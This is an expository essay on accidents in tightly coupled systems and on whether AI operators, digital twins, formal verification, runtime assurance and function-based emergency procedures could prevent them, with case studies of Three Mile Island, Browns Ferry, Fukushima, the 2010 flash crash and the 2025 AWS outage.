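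The corrections can also help reveal a problem. If random gauge errors were the only problem, they would raise the estimate about as often as they lowered it. If the gauge keeps reading below the prediction, water may be escaping, the gauge may be faulty or the model may be wrong. But someone who watches only the corrected estimate could miss a leak, because each correction brings the estimate closer to the reading.

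*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a digital twin of a test rig that imitates a small reactor. In the rig, four electric heaters with a total power of 15.7 kilowatts replace nuclear fuel and warm the first of three connected fluid loops. The twin's physical model divides the loops into 127 sections and estimates 247 quantities that no sensor measures, such as pipe wall temperatures. At Three Mile Island, a twin might have estimated the depth of water over the core in the same way, provided its model allowed the primary water to boil.

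To make faster predictions, Lim and colleagues trained a neural network on about an hour of recorded readings and on simulated data. In one test, it simulated nearly six minutes of operation in 0.57 seconds, about 600 times faster than real time. It overpredicted the heating power by 6.6 percent and underpredicted the electrical output by 42 percent. The rig has no generator, so it calculates the electrical output.

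The predicted temperatures were wrong by about 3°C on average, and nearly all were too low. This bias would reduce the safety margin for an operator worried about overheating, because the equipment would be hotter than the screen showed, although Lim and colleagues call the bias slightly conservative and say it improves safety margins. In a separate test, the largest errors came when the heater controls reached their limit, which happened in fewer than 2 percent of the training samples. An accident is likely to involve many such rarely recorded conditions.

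The testbed also includes GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. An operator can ask whether it is safe to raise the power, and the software sends GPT-4o the question with the current readings. The operator gets an answer in plain language, but the answer is no more reliable than the readings and predictions it is based on.

### Before an accident or during one

At 600 times real speed, a digital twin could simulate two hours of an accident in 12 seconds. Well before the crew at Three Mile Island decided to cut back the emergency pumps, they could have compared that choice with leaving the pumps on. But the program would have needed the right faults as input. Running two hours of simulation for each of the 499,500 possible pairs of faults among 1,000 parts would take one computer about 69 days. Ten thousand computers would need about ten minutes, and the crew decided in less than five.

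Engineers who search for accidents beforehand have no such deadline. They can run simulations for months and use the results to change the design, procedures or training, so that operators have less to work out during an accident. But they have to guess what condition the plant will be in. A search in 1978 would have had to assume a leaking relief valve and two closed feedwater valves. A twin running during the accident could have taken those facts from live readings, if the plant had had suitable sensors.

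### How to choose which accidents to simulate

The simplest search method is fault injection, in which engineers cause a fault in a simulation or test system and watch the result. The cloud benchmarks used this method, and simulated faults also supply training data for classifiers. Engineers who inject more than one fault at a time soon have too many combinations to try, so they need a way to choose among them.

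*Automated Failure Testing* (2016) describes how Netflix engineers and the computer scientist Peter Alvaro looked for failures that could stop the Netflix app from starting. Starting the app involves dozens of internal services, and testing every combination of failures would have taken about 2^100 experiments. Their program used records of successful requests to work out which services each success had depended on, and then disabled only those that might matter. In about 200 experiments, it found five potential failures, one of which was a combination of faults. The experiments used the real service, so they could reveal connections that no engineer had put in a model, but the owners of a reactor could not safely experiment this way.

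Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment combines a simulator with a tree of possible events. Traditionally, an analyst draws the tree in advance and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. In the dynamic form, the program runs the simulation until it reaches an uncertain event, such as whether a valve closes on command. It then splits the run into one where the valve closes and one where it sticks, and the simulated physics determines what happens next and when. The program can also simulate crews that cut back the emergency pumps after five minutes, after twenty or never.

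Ten such splits with two outcomes each produce 1,024 runs, and twenty produce more than a million. Programs therefore often drop branches whose probability falls below a cutoff. This saves time but can remove the accidents that matter most if the probabilities are wrong. For example, a cutoff of 1 in 10 million would have dropped the branch with both feedwater valves closed at Three Mile Island if the model had treated the closed valves as independent faults with a joint chance of 1 in 100 million.

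Adaptive stress testing steers the simulation towards failure. Researchers developed it to test a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. A learning program controls the disturbances in each simulated flight, such as sensor errors and delays in the pilots' reactions. It gets a higher score for bringing the aircraft closer together and for using likely disturbances. Suppose one collision requires a manoeuvre with a 1 in 10 chance, followed by a delay with a 1 in 20 chance, and another requires a sensor error with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The program should favour the first, which has a probability of 1 in 200.

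The engineers have to choose how to measure closeness to failure. The distance between two aircraft is an obvious measure, but choosing one for a reactor is harder. If engineers in 1978 had used the pressurizer level to measure how close the core was to running dry, the program would have directed its search away from the accident at Three Mile Island, because the level was rising.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

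Nancy Leveson, one of Perrow's critics, developed a different method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which needs neither a simulator nor probabilities. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They draw a diagram showing who or what controls each process, the commands sent, and the information returned. For each command, they consider whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these things.

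At Three Mile Island, one command available to the crew was to cut back the emergency pumps. This is dangerous when the reactor is losing water, so analysts would have asked why a crew might do it then. The crew might believe that the pressurizer level shows how much water covers the core. The analysts could have found this weakness, but a program that only injected equipment faults would not have tested for it, because the gauge was working. The diagram would not have shown the analysts that steam could push the level up during a leak. They would have needed to know the physics or run a simulation that included it.

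### The Browns Ferry fire

All of these methods except the Netflix one depend on a model or a diagram, which contains only the connections its makers included. Many normal accidents spread through shared space, maintenance errors or false design assumptions, which engineers have little reason to put in a model of how a plant works.

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were checking for air leaks around cables that passed through a wall by holding a candle near the seals and watching the flame. At one opening, a draught drew the flame into polyurethane foam, which caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged some 1,600 cables. In the control room, lamps brightened and dimmed, and emergency pumps started when they weren't needed. One reactor then lost its emergency cooling systems because the fire had damaged their cables. Its operators used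 pumps intended for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and the core was not damaged.

To reproduce the whole sequence, a twin would have needed to represent much more than the flow of water and heat:

| What happened | What the twin would have needed |
|---|---|
| Workers tested seals with a candle | Maintenance work as a possible source of fire |
| The draught drew the flame into the foam | Air pressure in both rooms and the material of the seals |
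| One fire disabled several systems | The route of each cable |
| Lamps and pumps behaved strangely | The false signals that damaged cables can produce |
| The crew used other pumps | Ways to use equipment outside its normal purpose |

A model that left out the cable routes would have treated the emergency systems as separate. If it gave each of four systems an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be one in a trillion. A search that began with likely accidents would hardly ever reach that case. The real chance of losing all four was at least as high as the chance of a serious fire where the cables ran together.

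Engineers could still have found the danger with a much less complete model that listed only the cables in each room and the equipment each cable served. A program could disable all the cables in one room at a time and check whether the reactor still had a way to cool its core. For a plant with 200 rooms, this would take 200 runs, and testing every pair of rooms would take another 19,900. The model would not need to include candles, foam or draughts, because the result would be much the same whatever started the fire.

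The best reply to the objection that models are incomplete is that people can know every connection in a system and still be surprised by what the connections do together. Michelson foresaw the misleading pressurizer level by working out the consequences of familiar physics. But a program can test the effects of equipment sharing a room only after someone decides that rooms matter. US regulators required plants to analyse fires area by area only after the fire at Browns Ferry showed the need. A search of the rooms would also miss common-cause failures unrelated to location, such as the same technician making the same mistake on two pumps.

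### Simulated crews and unbuilt reactors

Researchers have also begun to use language models to simulate the people in a system. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recreated the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. For each accident, DeepSeek-V3.2 played three people of different rank, who took turns discussing the situation. Each round began with the next event from the historical record.

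The researchers ran the Three Mile Island simulation 30 times. Twenty-three runs produced complete results, and ten of those met all the researchers' criteria for resembling the real crew. For Chernobyl, ten of 19 complete runs met them. In the Three Mile Island runs that met the criteria, the delay averaged 134.8 minutes, close to the historical 138. However, the criteria required a delay between 100 and 170 minutes.

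Xiao and colleagues also kept the agents' behaviour close to the real crew's. After each round, another model checked whether the agents were acting too early or reasoning better than the crew had. If they were, it sent them private instructions that corrected their behaviour. The researchers conclude that without these instructions, the agents would have revised their explanation sooner than the crew did. This is weak evidence that an AI operator would have done better, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had very probably learned about the accident during training.

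The method cannot yet find new interactions between a crew and a plant, because the plant's events are scripted. If an agent had closed the block valve after ten minutes, the next event would still have happened. Researchers could fix this by connecting the agents to a plant simulator that responds to their actions.

In August 2026, news reports described AI that could predict faults in reactors that nobody had built yet. The reports were based on a partnership announcement that contained no results. On 19 August, GSE Solutions, which makes training simulators for nuclear plants, said it would work with the AI company Nuclearn. Nuclearn plans to explore large numbers of simulated scenarios for risk and design analysis, and to help evaluate new designs, including small modular reactors. Unbuilt reactors are a natural use for simulation because changing a design is cheapest before construction,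 but they have no operating data that engineers could use to correct the model.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

Simulation tests a sample of the possible cases. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs produce no accident, engineers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 runs of that kind would produce one. A proof, by contrast, covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. For example, a program that reads a list of n items one at a time, starting at item 0 and stopping before item n, can never read past the end of the list, whatever the items are. Engineers can prove this without testing any lists.

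Proofs about real software are far longer, and experts used to need years to write them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with a company called Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. Claude wrote proofs that no input could cause a crash, and a separate program, Rocq, checked them, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

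EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Fuzz tests could never establish this, since even a 100-byte file can take about 10^241 forms. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them.

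The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory. According to OpenNET, the model leaves out several sequences of instructions running at once, code that the program loads from elsewhere as it runs, and hardware that malfunctions. Unplanned interactions are especially likely in these areas because separate parts affect one another there. Other teams are extending the method to more common processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers a complete program on the x86 processors found in many computers.

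A program can also run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, as the Mars Polar Lander's software did. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for cases where software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Engineers could have formally checked whether the lander's software could shut off the engines above the ground, but only if they had thought to state the rule against it and had included the stray signals from the legs in their model.

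*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives examples of AI models making mistakes in this part of the work. When researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of the database program etcd, it essentially reproduced a textbook description of the method etcd uses. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with the real code. In another case, an AI system had to translate the statement "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" for a proof checker. The correct value is 45, so the statement is false. But the system specified that x must be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. The translated statement therefore applied to no cases, so the checker would accept it as true.

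Testing can reveal some of these mistakes. Anthropic's project also produced a program that runs part of Python, with a proof that it followed a formal description of the language. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this version and the standard one, and the results agreed 99.95 percent of the time. According to OpenNET, the remaining differences, about 850, were known special cases. Engineers could check a reactor model against its plant in a similar way, but only under conditions that the plant can safely enter.

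## Can a system be kept safe without knowing what failed?

A shut-down reactor core will not melt while water covers it, whichever valve or pump has broken. A crew that can keep the core covered therefore has time to find out why it was losing water. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures around this idea.

### From naming the accident to protecting the core

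Hanauer (1982) explains in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that US emergency procedures had all been organised by event, such as a burst pipe, so crews had to recognise the event before they could follow the right steps. The crew at Three Mile Island failed to do this because their written description of a leak misled them. Hanauer, who worked for the NRC, wanted procedures that helped crews both diagnose the problem and protect a few critical safety functions.

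A critical safety function is one that has to continue if the barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public are to hold. *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for a plant in Alabama, ranks six of them:

| Priority | Function | Main readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping the nuclear reaction stopped | Reactor power and how fast it is changing |
| 2 | Cooling the core | Primary pressure, temperature at the core exit |
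| 3 | Carrying heat away through the steam generators | Their pressure and water level, feedwater flow |
| 4 | Keeping the primary circuit intact | Primary pressure and temperatures |
| 5 | Keeping the containment building intact | Pressure, radiation and sump level inside it |
| 6 | Keeping the right amount of primary water | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the reactor |

For each function, the crew works through a "status tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. The answers give the function a colour, from green (satisfied) through yellow and orange to red (in jeopardy). The crew deals with every red before any orange, and takes functions of the same colour in the order of the table. For example, it deals with a red for containment before an orange for core cooling, but after a red for core cooling. Every colour except green leads to a procedure for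 restoring the function, which the crew can follow without identifying the accident.

The ranking reverses the priorities of the crew at Three Mile Island, who worried most about a high pressurizer level. At Farley, that level belongs to the lowest-ranked function, and the crew judges core cooling from pressure and temperature, which together show how close the water is to boiling.

Farley's engineers kept a role for diagnosis. Automatic systems act first, and the crew then follows procedures that identify the accident. The function procedures, which don't identify it, are the last line of defence for combinations of failures that the plant's safeguards were not designed to handle. These combinations probably include Perrow's normal accidents.

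### Ginna's procedure for a lost heat sink

Rochester Gas and Electric's *Response to Loss of Secondary Heat Sink* (1990) is a procedure of this kind for the Ginna plant in New York State. It deals with a loss of feedwater to the steam generators, which lasted eight minutes at Three Mile Island. The crew begins the procedure if the status tree for the heat sink turns red, or if they cannot confirm a minimum flow of feedwater after a shutdown. Because this check is of flow, pumps running behind closed valves would not pass it.

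The crew then tries four sources of water in turn:

1. **Auxiliary feedwater.** They check the tank level, the power to the pumps and the positions of the valves, and look for a total flow above 200 gallons a minute.
2. **Main feedwater.** Before trying this, they stop the two pumps that circulate the primary water, because those pumps add heat.
3. **Standby auxiliary feedwater.** This is a separate set of pumps.
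4. **Condensate pumps.** These need a lower pressure, so the crew first has to bring at least one steam generator below 380 pounds per square inch.

If none of these works, they start again. But they stop searching if the water in either steam generator falls to 35 inches on its gauge, or if the pressure in the pressurizer reaches 2,335 pounds per square inch. They then cool the core by "bleed and feed". The emergency pumps feed cold water into the primary circuit, and the crew opens both pressurizer relief valves to bleed out hot water and steam. If the relief valves will not open, the crew opens vents on top of the reactor vessel and lowers the pressure in a steam generator until any available low-pressure source can fill it.

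The procedure also has a stricter rule for stopping the emergency pumps. With three running, the crew may stop one if the pressurizer level is above 13 percent and the primary water is more than 35°F below its boiling point. Stopping a second requires a margin of at least 100°F. At Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the pumps because of the level alone, about a minute before the water began to boil.

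### Leaving the pumps on

In bleed and feed, operators deliberately let water pour out through an open relief valve, as it did in the Three Mile Island accident, but they keep the emergency pumps running. If this works, the core at Three Mile Island would probably have stayed covered had the crew left their pumps alone. The President's Commission, which had asked for computer simulations of how the accident would have developed if the operators had acted differently, came to the same view.

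A rough calculation supports this. The pumps were delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute, or 139 pounds a second. The Special Inquiry Group estimated that at most 20 pounds a second was flowing into the drain tank early in the accident, about a seventh of what the pumps were delivering. After the crew cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute, the pumps supplied under 14 pounds a second. That may have been less than the leak, and the crew was also draining water. These figures are only a guide, because the leak rate changed and the pumps deliver less water against a higher pressure.

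Crystal River is the closest thing to a real test. The operator there left the pumps running while the relief valve was open, and the core was safe.

Three Mile Island had one rule that might have prevented the accident without anyone diagnosing the fault. Hanauer quotes the Commission's finding that a plant procedure required staff to close the block valve if the drain pipe got hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that for weeks, but the block valve was still open. If the staff had followed the rule, the relief valve could not have drained the reactor when it stuck open, but such a rule doesn't protect anyone if people get used to ignoring it.

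### How much diagnosis is still necessary?

Different accidents can have the same symptoms, a concern that *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises about the new approach. For example, a leak into the reactor building and a burst steam generator tube both lower the primary pressure. But with a burst tube, the crew also has to isolate the damaged steam generator, because radioactive water is escaping into the secondary circuit.

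Ginna's procedure therefore includes some diagnosis. The crew should not send water to a damaged steam generator if an undamaged one is available. They should not use the procedure if the flow is low because they reduced it themselves. But checking these conditions is much easier than working out which four of 1,000 parts have failed.

Hanauer describes early simulator exercises in which crews used function-based procedures for boiling water reactors against multiple failures and faulty instruments. He concluded that they had largely validated the approach. The evidence was weaker for pressurized water reactors like the one at Three Mile Island, because their guidelines were less advanced and their training simulators could not accurately reproduce boiling in the primary circuit. The guidelines also took a long time to settle. According to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*,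 the company produced the first revision of its emergency guidelines in 1983 and the second in 2005.

### Shutdown and cooling without a decision

Some protection works without anyone following a procedure. In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so the rods fall in and stop the reaction if the power to the magnets fails. At Farley, automatic systems also start auxiliary feedwater, and safety valves open by themselves if the pressure gets too high.

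Heat from radioactive decay is harder to deal with because it lasts much longer. In the designs that Hanauer reviewed, automatic systems shut down the reactor and began cooling it, but people had to manage the cooling after that.

Passive cooling reduces this dependence by using gravity and differences in density. *Primary Systems*, a training text, explains that a plant can circulate water without pumps if its steam generators are higher than its core. Water heated by the core becomes less dense and rises, then cools in the steam generators and sinks back. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor extends this idea with tanks of water above the core. Its designers intended it to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

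Passive cooling still depends on the state of the plant. Hanauer lists impaired natural circulation among the effects of boiling that the Three Mile Island crew failed to recognise. Steam can collect at the high points of the pipes and block the flow, so the water may stop circulating even though no part has broken.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers use a related method, runtime assurance, for controllers that are too complicated to verify. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, while a monitor tracks how close the system is to a safety limit. If the system gets too close, a simple controller that engineers have verified takes over. The complex controller can be a neural network, because safety does not depend on it being right.

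The takeover has to happen early enough for the backup to work. If L is the limit, r the rate at which the temperature is rising and t the time the backup needs, the latest takeover point is:

L − r × t

With a limit of 350 degrees, a rise of 2 degrees a second and a backup that needs 5 seconds, that is 350 − 2 × 5 = 340 degrees. A real system needs a larger margin:

| Assumption added | Take over by |
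|---|---|
| None | 340 degrees |
| The sensor may read 3 degrees too low | 337 degrees |
| A new reading arrives only once a second | 335 degrees |
| A fault could make the temperature rise by 6 degrees a second | 311 degrees |

The monitor can work without identifying why the temperature is rising, but its designers have to know how fast it could rise. An unforeseen failure might make it rise faster than they estimated. They could allow for a faster rise by lowering the takeover point, but if the system normally runs at 315 degrees, a takeover point of 311 would keep the complex controller switched off all the time.

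In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Darren Cofer and co-authors applied the method to a neural network that guided an aircraft as it taxied. They added several different monitors and used formal methods to build the most critical components. In their demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects. Taxiing is a favourable case, though, because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop.

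### Systems with no safe state nearby

Hanauer thought a jet was as complicated as a nuclear plant and harder to bring to a safe state, because the pilot has to land it first. A backup controller could level the wings and hold a safe altitude, giving the crew time to think. But the fuel would eventually run out, and landing with damaged controls may require knowing what is damaged.

A power grid can sometimes be kept stable before anyone knows what failed. Suppose customers are using 10,000 megawatts and a fault suddenly removes 800 megawatts of generation. The frequency of the current starts to fall, whichever power station has failed. Automatic equipment can stop the fall by disconnecting customers who are using about 800 megawatts, though sudden disconnections can also disturb the rest of the grid. Shutting down the whole grid would protect the generators, but hospitals and water pumps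 would lose power, and restoring it could take days.

The approach also fails if the accident disables the safety function itself, as the Browns Ferry fire nearly did with core cooling.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, an accident disabled both a cooling system and the instruments that should have revealed the problem. On 11 March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, and a tsunami then flooded their power supplies. Reactor 1 had a passive cooling system, but the loss of power closed some of its valves. Managers believed for hours that the system was working. That evening, a gauge showed water above the fuel, although the top of the core was probably already dry. A status tree that relied on the gauge would have shown the wrong colour.

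### What an AI operator could add

If a crew or a simple controller can protect the core without diagnosing the failure, H becomes much longer, and an AI operator no longer has to understand the failure within minutes. It could use the extra time to find the cause and return the plant to normal. It would still have a deadline because the water supply is limited. At Ginna, the crew has to start recirculating water once the main storage tank falls below 28 percent.

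An AI operator could also help carry out the procedures. Ginna's crew mostly tries the four sources of water one after another, while an AI operator could prepare several at once and estimate which would be ready in time. If the level in a steam generator were 95 inches and falling by 4 inches a minute, it would reach 35 inches in 15 minutes, so a pump that needed 20 minutes to start would be too late. Meanwhile, the AI operator could check the readings used in the status trees against other instruments, which might expose a false reading. If every listed option failed, it could search the plant's drawings for other equipment that could move water, as the crew at Browns Ferry had to do from their own knowledge.

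People may hesitate to take a drastic step that could prove unnecessary. Hanauer reports an informal survey in which Moray asked control room operators and plant engineers how they valued necessary, missed and unnecessary shutdowns. Their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. An AI operator could apply the same limit every time, but so could a simple automatic controller, which engineers could verify more easily.

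Designers would therefore have good reason to let the AI operator start safety functions, but not stop them based on its own diagnosis alone. For example, a separate controller could prevent the AI from turning off an emergency pump until the plant had the same boiling margin and pressurizer level that Ginna requires before its crew can do so.

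## Does a machine-speed response loosen or tighten coupling?

An AI operator could start an emergency pump within a second of a bad reading, while a crew might need several minutes. Whether this loosens the plant's coupling depends partly on how coupling is measured. Ohio University's review of Perrow compares the pace of events with human thinking times. By that standard, a plant is more loosely coupled for a machine that thinks faster, even if the plant itself is unchanged. Perrow's definition concerns how quickly a disturbance in one part reaches others. An automatic action can itself carry a disturbance, because it responds to a change in one part by changing another.

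### Delay, slack, substitution and sequence

The signs of tight coupling in *Accidents, Normal* come down to four features, and a fast automatic responder can push each of them either way:

| Feature of the system | How fast automation could loosen coupling | How it could tighten coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay:** whether the process can wait | It stops a disturbance before it spreads | It passes a disturbance on before people can step in |
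| **Slack:** spare supplies, equipment and staff | It corrects faults early and so uses less of the reserve | Owners cut reserves that seem unnecessary |
| **Substitution:** whether something else can do the job | It finds and starts a replacement quickly | It can use only the replacements it is connected to |
| **Sequence:** whether steps can change order | It works out a new order | It carries out a fixed order without stopping |

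The main argument for speed is that it shortens the delay in responding to a failure. An operator succeeds if U + A < H, where U is the time to understand the failure, A is the time for an action to work, and H is the time before serious harm. Suppose a leak will uncover a reactor core in 20 minutes. A crew that needs 15 minutes to understand the leak and 10 to stop it will be five minutes late. A machine that understood the leak in one minute would still need 10 to stop it, but would finish with nine minutes to spare.

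The argument against a faster response is that people sometimes use the delay to discover that responding would be a mistake. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* describes a false warning of a missile attack on the United States. The warning system constantly sent its command posts a test message in the same format as a real alert, with a zero for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a two. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers established that the alarm was false. When it recurred three days later, they again established this within three minutes. Neither the satellites nor the radar had detected a launch.

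A machine that responded to the first message within a second would have removed those three minutes. One that checked the satellites and radar first could have rejected the warning sooner than the officers did. The delay was useful only because people used it to make an independent check, so designers need to know what people use a delay for before removing it.

Perrow also found chemical plant operators who overrode a centralised automatic system to separate parts of the plant and shut down the affected ones by hand. They could loosen the coupling in this way only because the automation allowed them to take over.

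### Who gets the extra time?

Owners can use a faster response to make a plant safer or to get more out of it. For example, a chemical reactor might have the same limit of 350 degrees and rise of 2 degrees a second as in the runtime assurance case. A controller that responds in 5 seconds again lets the reactor run at up to 340 degrees, but people who need 60 seconds could let it run at only up to 230.

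If the owner installs the controller and keeps the reactor at 230 degrees, people still have 60 seconds to act when the controller fails. At 340 degrees they have five seconds, so they are no longer a useful backup. The reactor may produce more, but it is more tightly coupled than it was before the controller.

Perrow expected many owners to make the second choice. *Accidents, Normal* describes competitive demands to run risky systems "hotter, faster, bigger". His book uses skiing as an everyday example. As equipment and slopes improved, resorts advertised to novices, who had more accidents and ran into experienced skiers. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that backup equipment can encourage people to take more risks.

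A regulator could keep the reactor at 230 degrees by requiring enough time for people to respond without the controller. The owner would then be paying for a controller that raised safety but not output, and that expense is harder to justify to shareholders.

### Two good controllers and a late reading

Fast controllers can also make a disturbance worse when each of them works exactly as designed. Suppose the water in a tank is 10 centimetres too high. At each step, a controller reads the error and corrects by 1.2 times that amount. It overshoots slightly, but the error shrinks quickly:

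new error = error − 1.2 × error = −0.2 × error

An engineer now adds a second controller of the same kind as a backup, and neither takes account of the other. Both correct the same error:

new error = error − 1.2 × error − 1.2 × error = −1.4 × error

The error now changes sign and grows by 40 percent at every step. Testing either controller alone would not reveal the problem, because it depends on their combined correction, which has to stay below 2 times the error. Ten controllers that ignored one another would each have to correct by less than 0.2 times the error. Two controllers that split the correction, at 0.6 times the error each, would behave just like the original one.

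Delay has a similar effect. A single controller that corrects by 1.5 times the error is stable if its readings are current, because the error becomes −0.5 times its last value. If each reading arrives one step late, the controller corrects the error that existed a step ago:

new error = error − 1.5 × previous error

The table tracks the error in centimetres for all four cases. In the last case, the controller does nothing at first because its reading was taken before the disturbance.

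| Step | One controller, 1.2 | Two controllers, 1.2 each | One controller, 1.5 | One controller, 1.5, late reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −14 | −5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −27.4 | −1.25 | −20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 38.4 | 0.63 | −12.5 |
| 5 | About 0 | −53.8 | −0.31 | 17.5 |
| 6 | About 0 | 75.3 | 0.16 | 36.3 |

When the reading is one step late, the level settles only if each correction is smaller than the measured error. A controller that corrects a quarter of the error at each step would bring the level back without overshooting, but it would take longer.

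Acting more often does not solve this. Suppose readings take one second to arrive. A controller that acts once a second can correct up to the full error each time. If it acts ten times a second on readings that are still a second old, each correction can be at most about 15% of the error. Over a whole second, the faster controller can therefore correct only about one and a half times as much. To gain the full benefit of a faster controller, engineers also have to make the sensors faster.

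### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed what happened. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts of the company's last sale that large, made partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

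High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell rapidly and never hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they sold heavily to get rid of them. Their trading raised the total volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, and ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The price fell another 1.7 percent.

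The program was designed on the assumption that high volume meant the market could absorb more sales, but volume was rising while real buyers disappeared. The pressurizer level misled the crew at Three Mile Island in the same way.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) attributes the pause to a wide gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

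One recovery can't prove that the pause caused it, but the fund's later sales suggest that it did. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 or so much faster, in the next six minutes, yet prices rose throughout. The selling alone therefore doesn't explain the crash, and a momentary shortage of buyers probably mattered more. Five seconds was long enough for some buyers to return, so the pause seems to have restored slack, though it was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong.

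A single pause for the whole E-Mini market helped, but uncoordinated pauses by separate firms caused a second crisis. At about 2:45, many firms' systems stopped trading shares so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers for some shares. A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's own regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

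A lack of coordination caused most of the damage. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell, so strategies that were harmless on an ordinary day contributed to a crash under pressure. The market also had little slack, since the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had fallen by 55 percent before the sale began. Speed then let the disruption reach other markets. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), in his statement *Crash Cart*, describes how traders who exploit price differences between markets spread it within minutes.

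The fund's program followed a fixed rule and was not AI. Some trading firms may have used machine learning, but in their summary the regulators do not blame it for anything.

### The Amazon outage, 19–20 October 2025

A customer's program finds a cloud service by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). In October 2025, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) left the DNS entry for DynamoDB, one of its main databases, empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened.

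One program, the Planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three independent copies so that the work could continue if one failed. They interacted in this order:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan to every address entry.
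3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry for the Northern Virginia region. It relied on its earlier check, which was now out of date, and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up after its own work, deleted the old plan and with it every address in the entry.

This happened at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers had identified the faulty DNS entry by 12:38 a.m. and restored it by 2:25, so U was about 50 minutes and A was about an hour and 45 minutes. H was close to zero because new connections failed immediately, so a faster diagnosis could have shortened the outage but not prevented it.

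The trouble continued after the database was restored. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to all of them. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing and went back into the queue. From 4:14, engineers got the system making progress again by limiting new work and restarting some machines.

A backlog of network settings then delayed the connection of new servers. Automatic health checks failed on working equipment, so the automation removed it from service, then returned it when the next check succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off one part of this automation, which returned all the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. The last effects on customers' new servers and other main services ended at about 2:20 p.m., more than 14 hours after the start.

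This outage happened because the two Enactors did not coordinate their work. The first acted on an old reading, like the late controller in the table. If it had rechecked its plan's age in the same step that replaced the current plan, the old plan could not have overwritten the new one. A rule against deleting the plan in use would also have protected the addresses. Recovery then took longer because the systems lacked the slack to absorb so much delayed work at once. The sequence began with one process running unusually slowly, so high speed was not the original problem.

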